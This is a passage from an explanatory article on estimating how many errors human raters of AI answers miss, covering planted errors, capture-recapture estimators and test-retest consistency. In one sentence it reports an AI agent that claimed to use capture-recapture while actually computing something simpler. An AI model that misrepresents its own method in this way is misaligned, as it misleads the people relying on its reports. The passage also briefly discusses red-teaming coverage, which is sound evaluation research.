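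OpenAI's data contained natural errors that raters had overlooked. The researchers ran an AI critic on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique in front of them, and in 24% of these cases they said the critique had found something that substantially lowered their rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two percentages describe different sets of answers, and a critique may have swayed the contractors, but the results suggest that the set of natural errors lacked many of those that are hardest for people to see.

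Venkat and Anjali found the opposite, also for an automatic checker. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The checker withheld every answer with an error it tested for using a fixed rule, such as a reference to a nonexistent table. It withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with errors that an AI model had to judge, such as a wrong time period. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the system had produced on its own.

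Much of this success on planted errors was misleading, because the checker also withheld many correct answers. It withheld between 33% and 42% of the untouched copies, depending on the kind of error, and 35.7% of all correct answers. It was only eight percentage points more likely to withhold a naturally occurring wrong answer than a correct one.

Selection again explains at least part of the gap. The planted errors came from the list of failures that the designers had built the checker to catch. The model rarely made some of these errors, such as naming a table that didn't exist. Its typical failure was a valid query that answered a question the user hadn't asked. But the mix of errors can't explain the whole gap, because the lowest detection rate among the eight planted kinds was 70%, and no weighted average of the eight rates could be as low as 43.7%. Natural errors must have included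 kinds missing from the list, or been harder to detect than planted errors of the same kind.

Wrong labels could also explain the checker's low detection rate, because an AI model decided which answers were wrong. When Venkat and Anjali relabelled the answers with a rebuilt version of the labeller, 114 changed from wrong to right. If those 114 were right, and the checker had withheld them as often as other correct answers, its detection rate on the remaining wrong answers would be about 47%, still far below 70%.

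The two studies can both be right because they compared different sets of errors. OpenAI compared planted errors that contractors had deliberately made subtle with natural errors that people had already caught. Venkat and Anjali compared planted errors from the checker's own list with all the natural errors in their sample, caught or not. Neither result shows how planted errors in general compare with natural ones.

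To compare planted and natural errors fairly for human raters, a project would take a random sample of the work and identify the natural errors without relying on the raters' own verdicts, for example by running a thorough set of tests on each program. It would then plant errors of the same types in similar items and compare the miss rates. If rater A missed 50% of the natural reasoning errors and 30% of the planted ones, the planted errors were too easy. A few dozen natural errors would be enough to reveal a gap that large, but not a small one.

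The comparison would have to be repeated as the model changes. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval made wrong programs harder for students to recognise. Raters could therefore still score well on errors planted before such training while missing more of the model's actual errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* suggests training models to insert the bugs, which might make the bugs more like natural ones, but leaves this to future work.

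Practice on planted errors can also change what people look for. One of OpenAI's AI critics, trained mostly on inserted bugs, learned not to mention many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. Raters who get feedback on planted errors might do the same. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners improved over four years because they became more skilled or because they became familiar with the projected images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but the researchers advise replacing more, starting with the easiest, when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

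### When errors become more common

Even perfectly realistic planted errors can change how well raters work, because they make errors more common. People tend to miss targets that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Buser and colleagues cite a series of experiments on it, including one by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005). A 2013 study by Wolfe and others also found the effect in newly trained airport screeners. Airports project threats partly to counteract this effect, since real bombs are extremely rare, and partly to keep screeners motivated through feedback.

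One explanation comes from signal detection theory. Suppose each answer gives the rater some impression of how suspicious it is, and the rater flags it if the impression exceeds a threshold. Impressions of sound and flawed answers follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. With a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the centres of A's two curves are d = 1.8 standard deviations apart. A rater who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should move the threshold when the flawed share changes from p to q, by

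shift = [ln((1 − q)/q) − ln((1 − p)/p)] / d

A positive shift means that the rater needs stronger evidence before flagging an answer. If A followed this rule exactly, starting from the 20% in the running example, the error rates would change as follows:

| Flawed share | A's miss rate | A's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 2% |
| 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% |

Rater A has the same ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones in all three rows. Real raters probably adjust less than this, because they don't know the flawed share exactly and may not care equally about both kinds of mistake. Some misses may also be slips by raters who have become used to accepting everything quickly, and letting them correct their last verdict could catch these. But the calculation shows how a rater's miss rate can rise as a model improves, even if the new flaws are no harder to see than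 the old ones. The comparison of raters B and C at a flawed share of 5% assumed that their error rates stayed the same, so it was probably too optimistic.

Planted errors, like flawed gold items, barely change the share of flawed answers when a fifth are already flawed. But if the model were wrong only 2% of the time, planting errors in 50 of every 1,000 items would raise that share to about 7%. Raters might then find more natural errors than they did before the planting, in which case the project would underestimate their earlier miss rate.

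As with hidden gold items, this does no harm while the planting continues. It is a problem if the project tests its raters for a month and applies the result to labels from before or after that month. In that case, the project could assign raters at random to different planting rates, such as 1% and 10%, and give both groups the same set of planted errors. If the 10% group detects more of them, the frequency of errors affects detection, and the 1% rate gives the better estimate for ordinary work. The project should also compare how often the groups flag the untouched copies, since the signal detection account predicts more false alarms where errors are common.

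Frequent planting can also make raters less careful. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through projection may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the system added nothing to it. They recommend frequent covert tests to keep screeners alert to real threats. Similarly, a rater who knows about planted errors and gets immediate feedback could assume an answer is sound after learning that it contains no planted error. A project can prevent this by withholding feedback until the rater's verdicts on the whole batch are final.

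## Estimating how many errors no rater found

Planted errors measure how often raters miss errors that somebody else chose. The overlap between two raters' findings can be used to roughly estimate how many natural errors they both missed. If the raters work separately and find mostly the same errors, few are probably left, but if their findings hardly overlap, there are probably many more. This method is called capture-recapture and comes from counting animals. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013), Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord, and Lincoln arrived at it independently in 1930 while counting waterfowl.

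### Two catches and their overlap

Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. She later catches 80 fish, of which 20 carry a mark. Since a quarter of the second catch has marks, the 100 marked fish are presumably about a quarter of the population, which makes 400 fish. In general,

total = first catch × second catch / number caught both times

In the base case of the running example, A finds 140 flaws and B finds 120, of which 84 are the same. A therefore finds 70% of B's flaws (84 of 120). If A also finds 70% of all the flaws, there are 140 / 0.7 = 200 in total. The Lincoln–Petersen formula gives the same estimate, 140 × 120 / 84 = 200. The raters find 176 different flaws between them, so the estimate is that both missed 24, which is the true number in this example.

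The same counts give the miss rates. A missed 30% of the flaws that B found, and B missed 40% of the flaws that A found. The weak step is assuming that A catches the same share of all flaws as of the flaws B found, which is the conditional independence assumption again.

The estimate doesn't identify the 24 flawed answers that both raters missed. They are among the 708 answers that both accepted, and the other 684 are sound.

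### Planted errors in place of a second rater

A project with only one rater can estimate the number of missed errors by planting known errors and measuring what share the rater finds. Suppose rater A finds 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%, along with 140 natural ones. If A also found 70% of the natural errors, there were 140 / 0.7 = 200 of them, and A missed 60. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), trace this idea to Mills, who proposed it for software testing at IBM in 1972.

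With only 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for A's detection rate runs from 56% to 81%, so the total could be between 173 and 249. The estimate will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the natural ones. If A found 45 of the 50 for that reason, the project would estimate 156 natural errors and conclude that A had missed 16, when A had missed 60. Briand and colleagues report that Musa and others objected to Mills's method because they thought seeded defects were much easier to find. But the method needs no second rater, so the estimate doesn't depend on whether two raters would overlook the same errors.

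### Small counts

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate behaves badly when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer at all when the overlap is zero. Chapman proposed a correction in 1951. If A finds a flaws, B finds b and both find m,

total = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Webster and Kemp argue that this is often too small. They use Bayes' theorem to work out how probable each possible total is, given the counts, and they treat all totals as equally likely beforehand. A small overlap is compatible with some very large totals, so the average of this distribution lies above its most probable value, which is roughly what Chapman's formula gives. For two people who both search for everything, the average number of missed flaws is approximately

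missed = (a − m + 1)(b − m + 1) / m

Suppose A finds 7 flaws in a small batch and B finds 6:

| Found by both | Different flaws found | Total, Lincoln–Petersen | Total, Chapman | Total, Webster and Kemp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 9 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 12 |
| 2 | 11 | 21 | 17.7 | 26 |
| 1 | 12 | 42 | 27 | 54 |
| 0 | 13 | No answer | 55 | No answer |

One shared flaw more or less can double the estimate, so an estimate from a batch this small isn't very informative, whichever formula a project uses. With larger overlaps, the choice of formula hardly matters. Webster and Kemp describe a literature review in which one author found 177 relevant papers, the other found 265, and 171 of these were found by both. Their formula estimates 3.9 missed papers, and Chapman's estimates 3.3. In the running example, the two formulas give 25 and 24 missed flaws.

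Their figures also depend on treating all totals as equally likely. Webster and Kemp show that assuming from the start that smaller totals are more likely lowers the estimate. In the table row with four shared flaws, one such assumption lowers it from 3 missed flaws to 2, while Chapman's estimate is 1.2.

The usual formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate, from Seber, is

s² = (a + 1)(b + 1)(a − m)(b − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

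For the base case this gives s = 7.4 and a 95% interval from 185 to 214 flaws. An interval of this kind can extend below the number of flaws that the raters have already found. To avoid that, one can calculate it for the number of missed flaws, M, on a logarithmic scale:

from M / C to M × C, where C = exp(1.96 × √ln(1 + s²/M²))

In the base case, this gives 13 to 43 missed flaws. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson tested log-normal intervals on inspection data in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (2002) and noted that most earlier research had reported only single estimates.

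### What has to be true

The estimate depends on four conditions in addition to a reasonably large overlap.

- **Every reported flaw is real.** A and B also raise false alarms. If the project used their raw flags, it would calculate 220 × 160 / 88 = 400 flaws, twice the true number. Somebody therefore has to check all 292 answers that at least one of them flagged.
- **The project can tell when two reports concern the same flaw.** If it failed to match 10 of the 84 shared flaws because the raters described them differently, the estimate would rise to 140 × 120 / 74 = 227. Wrongly treating two different flaws as one would lower it.
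- **The items don't change between the two reviews.** If someone fixes A's findings before B starts, B can't find them again.
- **The raters work separately.** If B sees A's flags and looks harder at those answers, the overlap grows and the estimate falls.

Matching is difficult when an answer is long and contains several errors, especially if raters only report how many they found. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that the counts alone can be enough. Two raters' counts rise and fall together across items because both respond to the same errors, and the strength of this link reveals how many there are:

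errors per item = (A's average count × B's average count) / covariance of the counts

In a simulation of 100 items with an average of ten defects each and inspectors who found 40% and 70% of them, the estimates averaged 10.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The formula assumes that the number of errors per item follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If a few answers are much worse than the rest, so that the variance is twice the mean, the formula gives half the true number.

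### When raters miss the same flaws

In the shared-miss case, A and B still find 140 and 120 flaws, but 110 of them are the same. The estimated total is 140 × 120 / 110 ≈ 153. Since the raters found 150 different flaws, the estimate implies that they missed 3, when they missed 50. It also puts A's miss rate at 8% instead of 30%.

The interval does not reveal the problem. Calculated on the logarithmic scale, it runs from 151 to 159 flaws, which is much narrower than in the base case and far below 200. The correction that Webster and Kemp recommend helps little, raising the estimated number of missed flaws only to 3.1.

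This can happen even when the raters never communicate, because some flaws are harder to find than others. In the example with 120 obvious and 80 subtle flaws, suppose two raters each miss 10% of the obvious ones and 60% of the subtle ones. Each finds 140 flaws, and 110 of these are the same, so together they find 170. The estimated total is 178, which implies that they missed 8, but they really missed 30. If the project could sort the flaws by difficulty and estimate each group separately, it would get about 120 and 79, which is nearly right. Briand and colleagues cite a simulation by Vander Wiel and Votta in which grouping defects improved the estimates. Grouping real flaws is harder, because nobody knows in advance exactly which ones are subtle.

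Webster and Kemp acknowledge that the method fails worst when some items are much harder to find than others, but they consider a lower bound better than no estimate. That is reasonable if the project reports the estimate as a minimum.

The estimate can also be too high if the raters have different strengths. Suppose 100 flaws are wrong figures and 100 are wrong citations. A finds 90% of the wrong figures and 30% of the wrong citations, and B does the reverse. Each finds 120 flaws, but they have only 54 in common, so the estimate is 267 instead of 200.

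### Three or more raters

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate extends to any number of raters. If A, B and C find a, b and c flaws, the estimated total N is the number that satisfies

different flaws found = N × [1 − (1 − a/N)(1 − b/N)(1 − c/N)]

This allows raters to differ in skill but still treats all flaws as equally hard. The statistician Anne Chao developed estimators that rely on the flaws that only one or two raters found, since those are the most like the flaws that nobody found. A version for raters of differing skill takes each pair of raters, multiplies the number of flaws that only one of them found by the number that only the other found, and adds up the products:

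missed = (sum of the products) / (number of flaws that exactly two raters found)

With two raters, this is the same as Lincoln–Petersen. With more, it is a lower bound, apart from chance, as long as the flaws that are hard for one rater tend to be hard for the others. The next table shows what the two methods would give for the 120 obvious and 80 subtle flaws if every rater had the same miss rates as before:

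| Raters | Different flaws found | Really missed by all | Missed, if flaws were equally hard | Missed, Chao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 170 | 30 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 183 | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 190 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Chao's estimate is close to the truth only with four raters. The other method becomes less accurate as more raters join, because repeated finds of the same obvious flaws lead to an estimate that few flaws of any kind remain.

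Papers often give Chao's formula in a simpler form, f₁² / 2f₂, where f₁ is the number of flaws found once and f₂ the number found twice. This form works well when there are many raters. With k equally good raters, it should be multiplied by (k − 1)/k, which halves it for two raters. In the base case, the simple form gives 50 missed flaws, about twice the true 24, so it is no longer a lower bound.

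A third rater can also reveal that two others share blind spots. In the shared-miss case, C finds 160 flaws, and C's mistakes are independent of A's and B's. A and C have 112 flaws in common, which gives 140 × 160 / 112 = 200. B and C have 96 in common, which also gives 200. A and B give only 153, which shows that their mistakes are related. If C had the same blind spots, all three pairs would give similar estimates, all too low. Chun (2006), in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model*, builds the correlations between inspectors into the estimate. Chun reports that, in a numerical analysis, this outperforms models that assume independence.

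Having an expert review a sample of the answers is a more reliable check. If A and B had both missed only 3 flaws, an expert who reviewed 100 of the 734 answers they both accepted would most likely find none. In the shared-miss case, the expert would find about seven.

### Tests on software inspections

Software engineers have compared these estimates with known numbers of defects, but Eick and colleagues didn't know the true number when they first applied capture-recapture to inspections of software designs. They instead asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but they could hardly have known about defects they had all overlooked.

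Briand and colleagues used documents whose defects were known. Professionals at NASA had separately inspected requirements documents, which describe what a piece of software should do. The defects had occurred naturally, and some were found only later in development. The researchers formed every possible team from the available inspectors and compared the estimates with the known totals.

The typical estimate was too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no method was accurate enough. With four or five, the best methods allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, and their median error was between 5% and 16%. Allowing for differences between inspectors added little. The researchers note that the data came from a very mature organisation, where such differences didn't seem to matter much, and that they might matter more where inspections also serve to train junior engineers.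 The estimates may have been even further below the true number of defects than these figures suggest, because the known totals would also leave out any defect that never came to light.

Chao's estimators had the smallest typical errors, but sometimes produced extremely high estimates. In *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (1998), Briand, El Emam and Freimut measured these overestimates for the NASA documents. With two inspectors, the worst estimate from one of Chao's methods was about four times the true number, and with six it was still more than double. The method also produced no estimate for 29% of the two-person teams, because it divides by the number of defects that exactly two inspectors found, which can be zero. In the earlier study, the researchers had preferred a jackknife estimator, which also uses the defects that few inspectors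 reported. It fails less often, but still overestimated by as much as 87% with five inspectors.

To avoid such outliers, the 1998 study combined the jackknife with a method that ranks the defects by how many inspectors found each one, fits a falling curve to the counts, and extends the curve to estimate how many more defects there are. The researchers used the curve's estimate if the curve fitted well, and the jackknife's otherwise. With four or more inspectors, the combination was about as accurate as the jackknife alone and had no extreme outliers. But the researchers designed and tested the rule on the same data, and recommended checking it on other data.

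Many inspections involve only two people. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated two-person inspections of a document with 30 defects under 48 sets of conditions, 1,000 times each. Chapman's estimator did best overall and always produced an estimate, but its accuracy depended heavily on how much the defects varied in difficulty. With two good inspectors and only easy defects, the median error was zero. When a third of the defects were very hard to find, the estimate was typically 27% too low, and when two-thirds were, it was 53% too low.

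El Emam and Laitenberger argue that an estimate's accuracy matters less than whether it leads to the right decision about a second inspection. Suppose a team wants to find at least 57% of defects and finds 20 of 30. An estimate of 24 total defects is 20% too low, but the team would still correctly decide to stop. They compared decisions based on Chapman's estimate with the common practice of never inspecting again.

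With a target of 57%, Chapman's estimate led to the right decision at least 70% of the time in only 8 of the 48 conditions, and in all eight, never inspecting again was at least as good. With a target of 70%, it reached that level in 16 conditions and was usually much better than never inspecting again. The estimate therefore helped most when the inspectors had done poorly compared with the target, but a team doesn't know beforehand whether they have. Unlike the 1997 study, El Emam and Laitenberger recommend the estimator for two inspectors, though they describe the results as not fully satisfying.

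Projects that rate AI answers would probably find it harder to get good estimates than these inspection teams did, because they often have only two verdicts per answer, whereas several people read each requirements document closely. But a project with thousands of answers has far more flaws to count than the 30 or so in an inspected document, so less of the error in its estimate would come from chance and more from the raters' shared blind spots.

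### Recent uses on AI systems

A short search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found few uses of capture-recapture on AI systems, and none that estimated how many errors human raters had missed. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses Chao's formula to estimate how many useful prompt changes the researchers' search had missed. They treat the result as a minimum that applies only to their search method. They also call f₁² / 2f₂ the total number of changes, though it normally estimates only the unseen ones.

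In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), researchers told an AI agent to use capture-recapture to estimate how many unique documents a collection of sources held. The agent said it was using the method but calculated something simpler. After a correction, its estimate was closer to the truth but still too high. *SENECA* (2026) estimates a related quantity, the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. One of its tests examined whether such estimates help detect wrong answers from language models.

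This kind of estimate seems well suited to red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, because a red team never knows how many weaknesses it has missed. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports six measures, including how quickly its system finds new weaknesses and how many of six threat categories it covers, but none estimates how many weaknesses remain. Two red teams that worked separately could estimate that number from their logs if they agreed on when two attacks exploit the same weakness. The estimate would probably be too low, because both teams would tend to find the easy weaknesses first.

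## Asking the same rater twice

Capture-recapture compares the work of two people, but a project with only one rater can show that person some of the items again later and count how many verdicts change. Researchers call this a test-retest study, and it needs no answer key or expert. If an item has one right answer and the rater's verdict changes, at least one verdict was wrong. If the verdict stays the same, it could be right or wrong.

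Asking the same rater twice measures stability, which is whether raters agree with themselves over time. According to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), Krippendorff distinguished this kind of reliability from two others, reproducibility (agreement with other raters) and accuracy (agreement with a given standard).

### Designing the repeat

Suppose the project wants rater A to rejudge 100 of the 1,000 answers in the running example. It should draw the 100 at random, because A would change more verdicts on answers that seemed doubtful than on ordinary work.

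The second round should use the same instructions, interface and time limit as the first, and A must not see the earlier verdicts. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) did this when it had a person label news texts again. A also shouldn't be able to tell which answers are repeats, because a rater who suspects a consistency check may try to recall the first verdict. Mixing the 100 repeats with 300 new answers makes them harder to recognise, and the project needs verdicts on the new answers anyway.

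The order should change too. Otherwise, an answer that looked good because it followed a terrible one would follow the same one again. If raters choose between two answers, the project should also swap the sides. Suppose A can't decide on 20% of pairs and always clicks the left-hand answer for those. A would repeat every verdict and look perfectly consistent if the layout stayed the same, but would contradict the first verdict on all of those pairs if the sides were swapped.

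Showing raters their earlier verdicts, instead of having them rate again from scratch, can reveal errors they missed the first time. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations and later review their own marks, without telling them whose marks they were. The translators kept 81% of the marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 83% for English to German. They also added new marks equal to 30% and 41% of the original number. If every decision in the review was correct, the translators had first missed about 25% and 31% of the errors found. They probably missed some other errors both times.

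This kind of review is less useful for finding false alarms. Riley and colleagues added false error marks at random places in one document for each language pair. On average, reviewers left 13% of these marks unchanged for one pair and 25% for the other. One reviewer kept 79%.

### How long to wait

If the gap between rounds is too short, raters remember their verdicts. Suppose rater A would change 18% of verdicts with no memory of the first round, but remembers half of them and repeats those. A would then change only 9%.

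If too much time passes between the two ratings, the rater may have learned more about the subject or come to read the guideline differently. For items without a single right answer, a rater can also change their mind without either rating being a mistake.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves, although the measure is irrelevant to many of the others. Fifteen of the 56 gave too little information to work out the gap between the two ratings. Most of the rest repeated the items in the same session, and the longest gap was a year. Two papers compared different gaps, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. In both, consistency fell as the gap grew, possibly because memories faded, views changed or both.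 The team chose a two-week gap for their own experiment.

The direction of the changes can help separate these explanations. If the rater hasn't changed, switches from accepting to flagging should be about as common as the reverse, however many of the answers are flawed. Suppose 18 of A's 100 verdicts change, and 15 of those go from accepting to flagging. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a hundred tries, so A has probably become stricter, and the two rounds have different error rates.

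Some projects get repeats without planning them. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) is based on medieval Latin documents whose grammar the author labelled alone. The documents are so formulaic that the same phrases came up again weeks or months later, and the author had no record of the earlier decisions. The author treats the resulting consistency figures as an upper bound, because repeated phrases are the easiest to label the same way.

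Repeats also take up time that could go to new items. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* adds that they can encourage carelessness, and that tired raters tend to relax their standards. Repeats done at the end of a long day would therefore also measure the effects of fatigue.

### What a changed verdict proves

Suppose every item has one right answer and A changes 18 of 100 verdicts. As with the two expert panels, each disagreement means at least one error, so the two rounds contain at least 18 errors among 200 verdicts, and A's average error rate over them is at least 9%. In general,

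average error rate ≥ disagreement rate / 2

This holds for any number of answer options and regardless of why A made the mistakes.

A more precise estimate requires an assumption about the mistakes. Suppose the items are yes/no questions and A has the same chance e of a slip on every one, independently in each round. The verdicts differ if the first is wrong and the second right, or the reverse, so

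disagreement rate = 2e(1 − e)

If e is 10%, the disagreement rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. To go from an observed disagreement rate D to the slip rate, the formula becomes

e = [1 − √(1 − 2D)] / 2

For D = 18%, the estimated error rate is 10%, slightly more than the minimum of 9%, because A gives the same wrong verdict twice on 1% of the items. The equation also has a second solution, 90%. A rater who misread the instructions, and so flagged sound answers and accepted flawed ones, would change just as many verdicts as a good rater.

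With only 100 repeats, the 95% interval for the disagreement rate runs from 12% to 27%, which corresponds to slip rates from 6% to 16%. Smaller checks provide very little information. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), three evaluators each judged three items twice. Two of them repeated all three verdicts and the other repeated two, for an overall consistency of eight out of nine, or 89%. The interval for that rate runs from 57% to 98%, and an evaluator who flipped a coin for every verdict would have a one-in-eight chance of repeating all three.

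### Errors that come back the same

Many mistakes are stable errors rather than slips. The rater makes them both times, so asking twice can't reveal them. If A doesn't know that a certain drug is dangerous for children, then in both rounds A will accept an answer that recommends it for a child. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, students checked programs with a few simple tests, and they would probably have accepted many of the same wrong programs a second time.

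Suppose a rater is always wrong on some share of items and slips on 10% of the others:

| Always wrong on | Verdicts that change | Minimum error rate | Estimate from the slip formula | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of items | 18.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 10% of items | 16.2% | 8.1% | 8.9% | 19% |
| 30% of items | 12.6% | 6.3% | 6.8% | 37% |

The worst rater looks the most consistent, because slips can show up on fewer items when more errors are stable. A rater who never slips would never change a verdict, even if they were always wrong on the same 10% of items. Neither would the person in the running example who accepts everything without reading it.

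These are all cases of one rule. If the chance of an error differs from item to item, then

disagreement rate = 2 × average × (1 − average) − 2 × variance

where the average and the variance are those of the error chances over all the items. The slip formula assumes that the variance is zero, so it underestimates the average error rate whenever some items are harder for the rater than others. Rater A is wrong on 14% of the 1,000 answers. If all of A's mistakes were independent slips, with a 30% chance on flawed answers and 10% on sound ones, A would change about 228 verdicts in a second round, and the slip formula would give 13%. If all of the mistakes were stable, A would change none.

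An expert's check of the same rater makes repeats more informative. Suppose a blind expert finds that A is wrong on 14% of answers, and A changes 10% of verdicts in a second round. If A has some stable errors and an equal chance of slipping on everything else, the two figures determine both quantities:

slip rate = disagreement rate / (2 × accuracy) = 0.10 / (2 × 0.86) = 5.8%

Stable errors then affect about 8.7% of the answers. The project could have A judge every answer three times and keep the majority verdict, which would remove most of the slips and lower A's error rate from 14% to about 9.6%. More repetition could not lower the rate below 8.7% because the stable errors would remain, but training might reduce them.

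Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, define reliability as whether a measurement can be repeated and validity as whether it is correct. AI judges can repeat their own answers more exactly than people do without being more accurate. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, GPT-4o agreed with its own earlier labels more than the human annotator did with theirs (0.93 against about 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) had people and an AI model score how much different parts of research papers contributed. The model was again more consistent, but the paper warns that this doesn't show it was more accurate.

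Some projects still reward consistency. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that combines raters' agreement with themselves and with others into a score, which projects can use to weight the raters' labels. On self-agreement alone, the rater in the table who is wrong 37% of the time would score higher than the one who is wrong 10% of the time. It is safer to use self-agreement only to catch raters who contradict themselves very often.

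### Repeats in preference data

Large preference datasets rarely contain deliberate repeats. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead examines cases in two datasets where one person rated similar material more than once. On 100-point scales, people in PRISM scored chatbots' replies and people in PluriHarms scored how harmful prompts were. The paper uses a language model to find similar prompts and counts a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differ by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. An appendix counts 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 55% were inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

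None of these figures is a test-retest rate, because they compare similar items rather than identical ones. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had the same prompt, but only 65 also had the same reply. In the others, the person scored different text and may have had good reason to give different scores.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, but it has seven pairs of similar ones. Ghafouri and colleagues considered the prompts in three of the pairs equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt was clearly worse. For example, they thought a question about gaining the trust of children under 12 was worse than one about teenagers. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were cases in which the rater gave the worse prompt the higher score, as the researchers expected.

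On the three equivalent pairs, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Two of these prompts asked, in different words, how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person scored them 100 and 0. But the average score was about 15 points lower for the second wording. Random slips would mostly cancel out in an average over 91 people, so either the wording affected people's scores, as Ghafouri and colleagues conclude, or the second request really was somewhat milder.

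The closest thing to a true repeat is 44 PRISM pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. The two scores in a pair differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real opinion, and that in 14 the rater had made one up on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other.

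Four of the 44 cases looked like ordinary mistakes. In one, a person scored the same reply, which only repeated the prompt, 47 one time and 1 the other. The researchers acknowledge that classifying the cases takes judgment. They chose them because the scores conflicted, so the cases can't show how often people contradict themselves on identical items.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) included planned repeat judgments. In the study, 87 people chose between two chatbot answers to questions from their own past chats, one that drew on stored information about them and one that didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. In each of the 75, they had originally preferred one answer over the other.

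| First choice | Same side three days later | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% | 41% to 74% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% | 60% to 84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% | 57% to 77% |

If every participant had a settled preference on each pair, the 32% that changed would imply an average error rate of at least 16%, or 20% by the slip formula. But the 32% includes moves from "slightly better" to "about the same", and some people may have changed their minds. Stronger preferences appear more stable, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The intervals should be wider than shown, because all 75 comparisons come from ten people. The researchers tested their preference model only on pairs with a "much better" verdict, which is reasonable, although participants changed about a quarter of those verdicts too.

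Some researchers report a correlation between the two rounds instead of the share of verdicts that changed. When annotators scored 50 papers again for *From Citations to Contributions*, the rank correlation between the rounds was 0.89. They mostly agreed with their earlier judgments about which sections mattered, but varied in how much weight they gave each one. A correlation can be this high even when the scores have shifted, so it doesn't translate into a disagreement rate.

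### Comparing raters with themselves and with others

Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that self-agreement can help explain why raters disagree with one another. They propose this table:

| | Raters disagree with one another | Raters agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Each rater is consistent over time** | Differing perspectives; a subjective item | A straightforward item; good-quality labels |
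| **Each rater is inconsistent over time** | An ambiguous or difficult item; poor-quality labels | Systematic errors, or a change in the values of a whole population |

Two people who stick to opposite verdicts probably hold different views, while people who keep changing their verdicts are probably unsure. But consistent disagreement can also come from a stable error. If rater A repeatedly accepts a program that crashes and rater B repeatedly flags it, the table would classify the program as subjective.

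Abercrombie and colleagues tested the table on four tasks, including spotting offensive language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they chose 50 items on which earlier raters had disagreed, and 16 crowdworkers labelled all of the items twice, two weeks apart. On average, the workers agreed with themselves on 74.2% of items and with one another on 66.7%. Two researchers then classified the items on which raters had disagreed, or changed their own verdicts, as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The researchers often disagreed with each other, and their classifications were not significantly related to the agreement rates. Abercrombie and colleagues conclude that their experiments failed to validate the theory, though they note that the study was small.

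The comparison still helps separate disagreement due to raters' inconsistency from disagreement due to differences between them. If one rater flags an item with probability p and another with probability q, independently each time, the average of their self-agreement rates is higher than their agreement with each other by exactly (p − q)². When p = q, they disagree with each other only as often as they disagree with themselves. The bottom-right cell of the table should therefore be nearly empty, since inconsistent raters can agree with one another more than with themselves only by chance or if their views change together.

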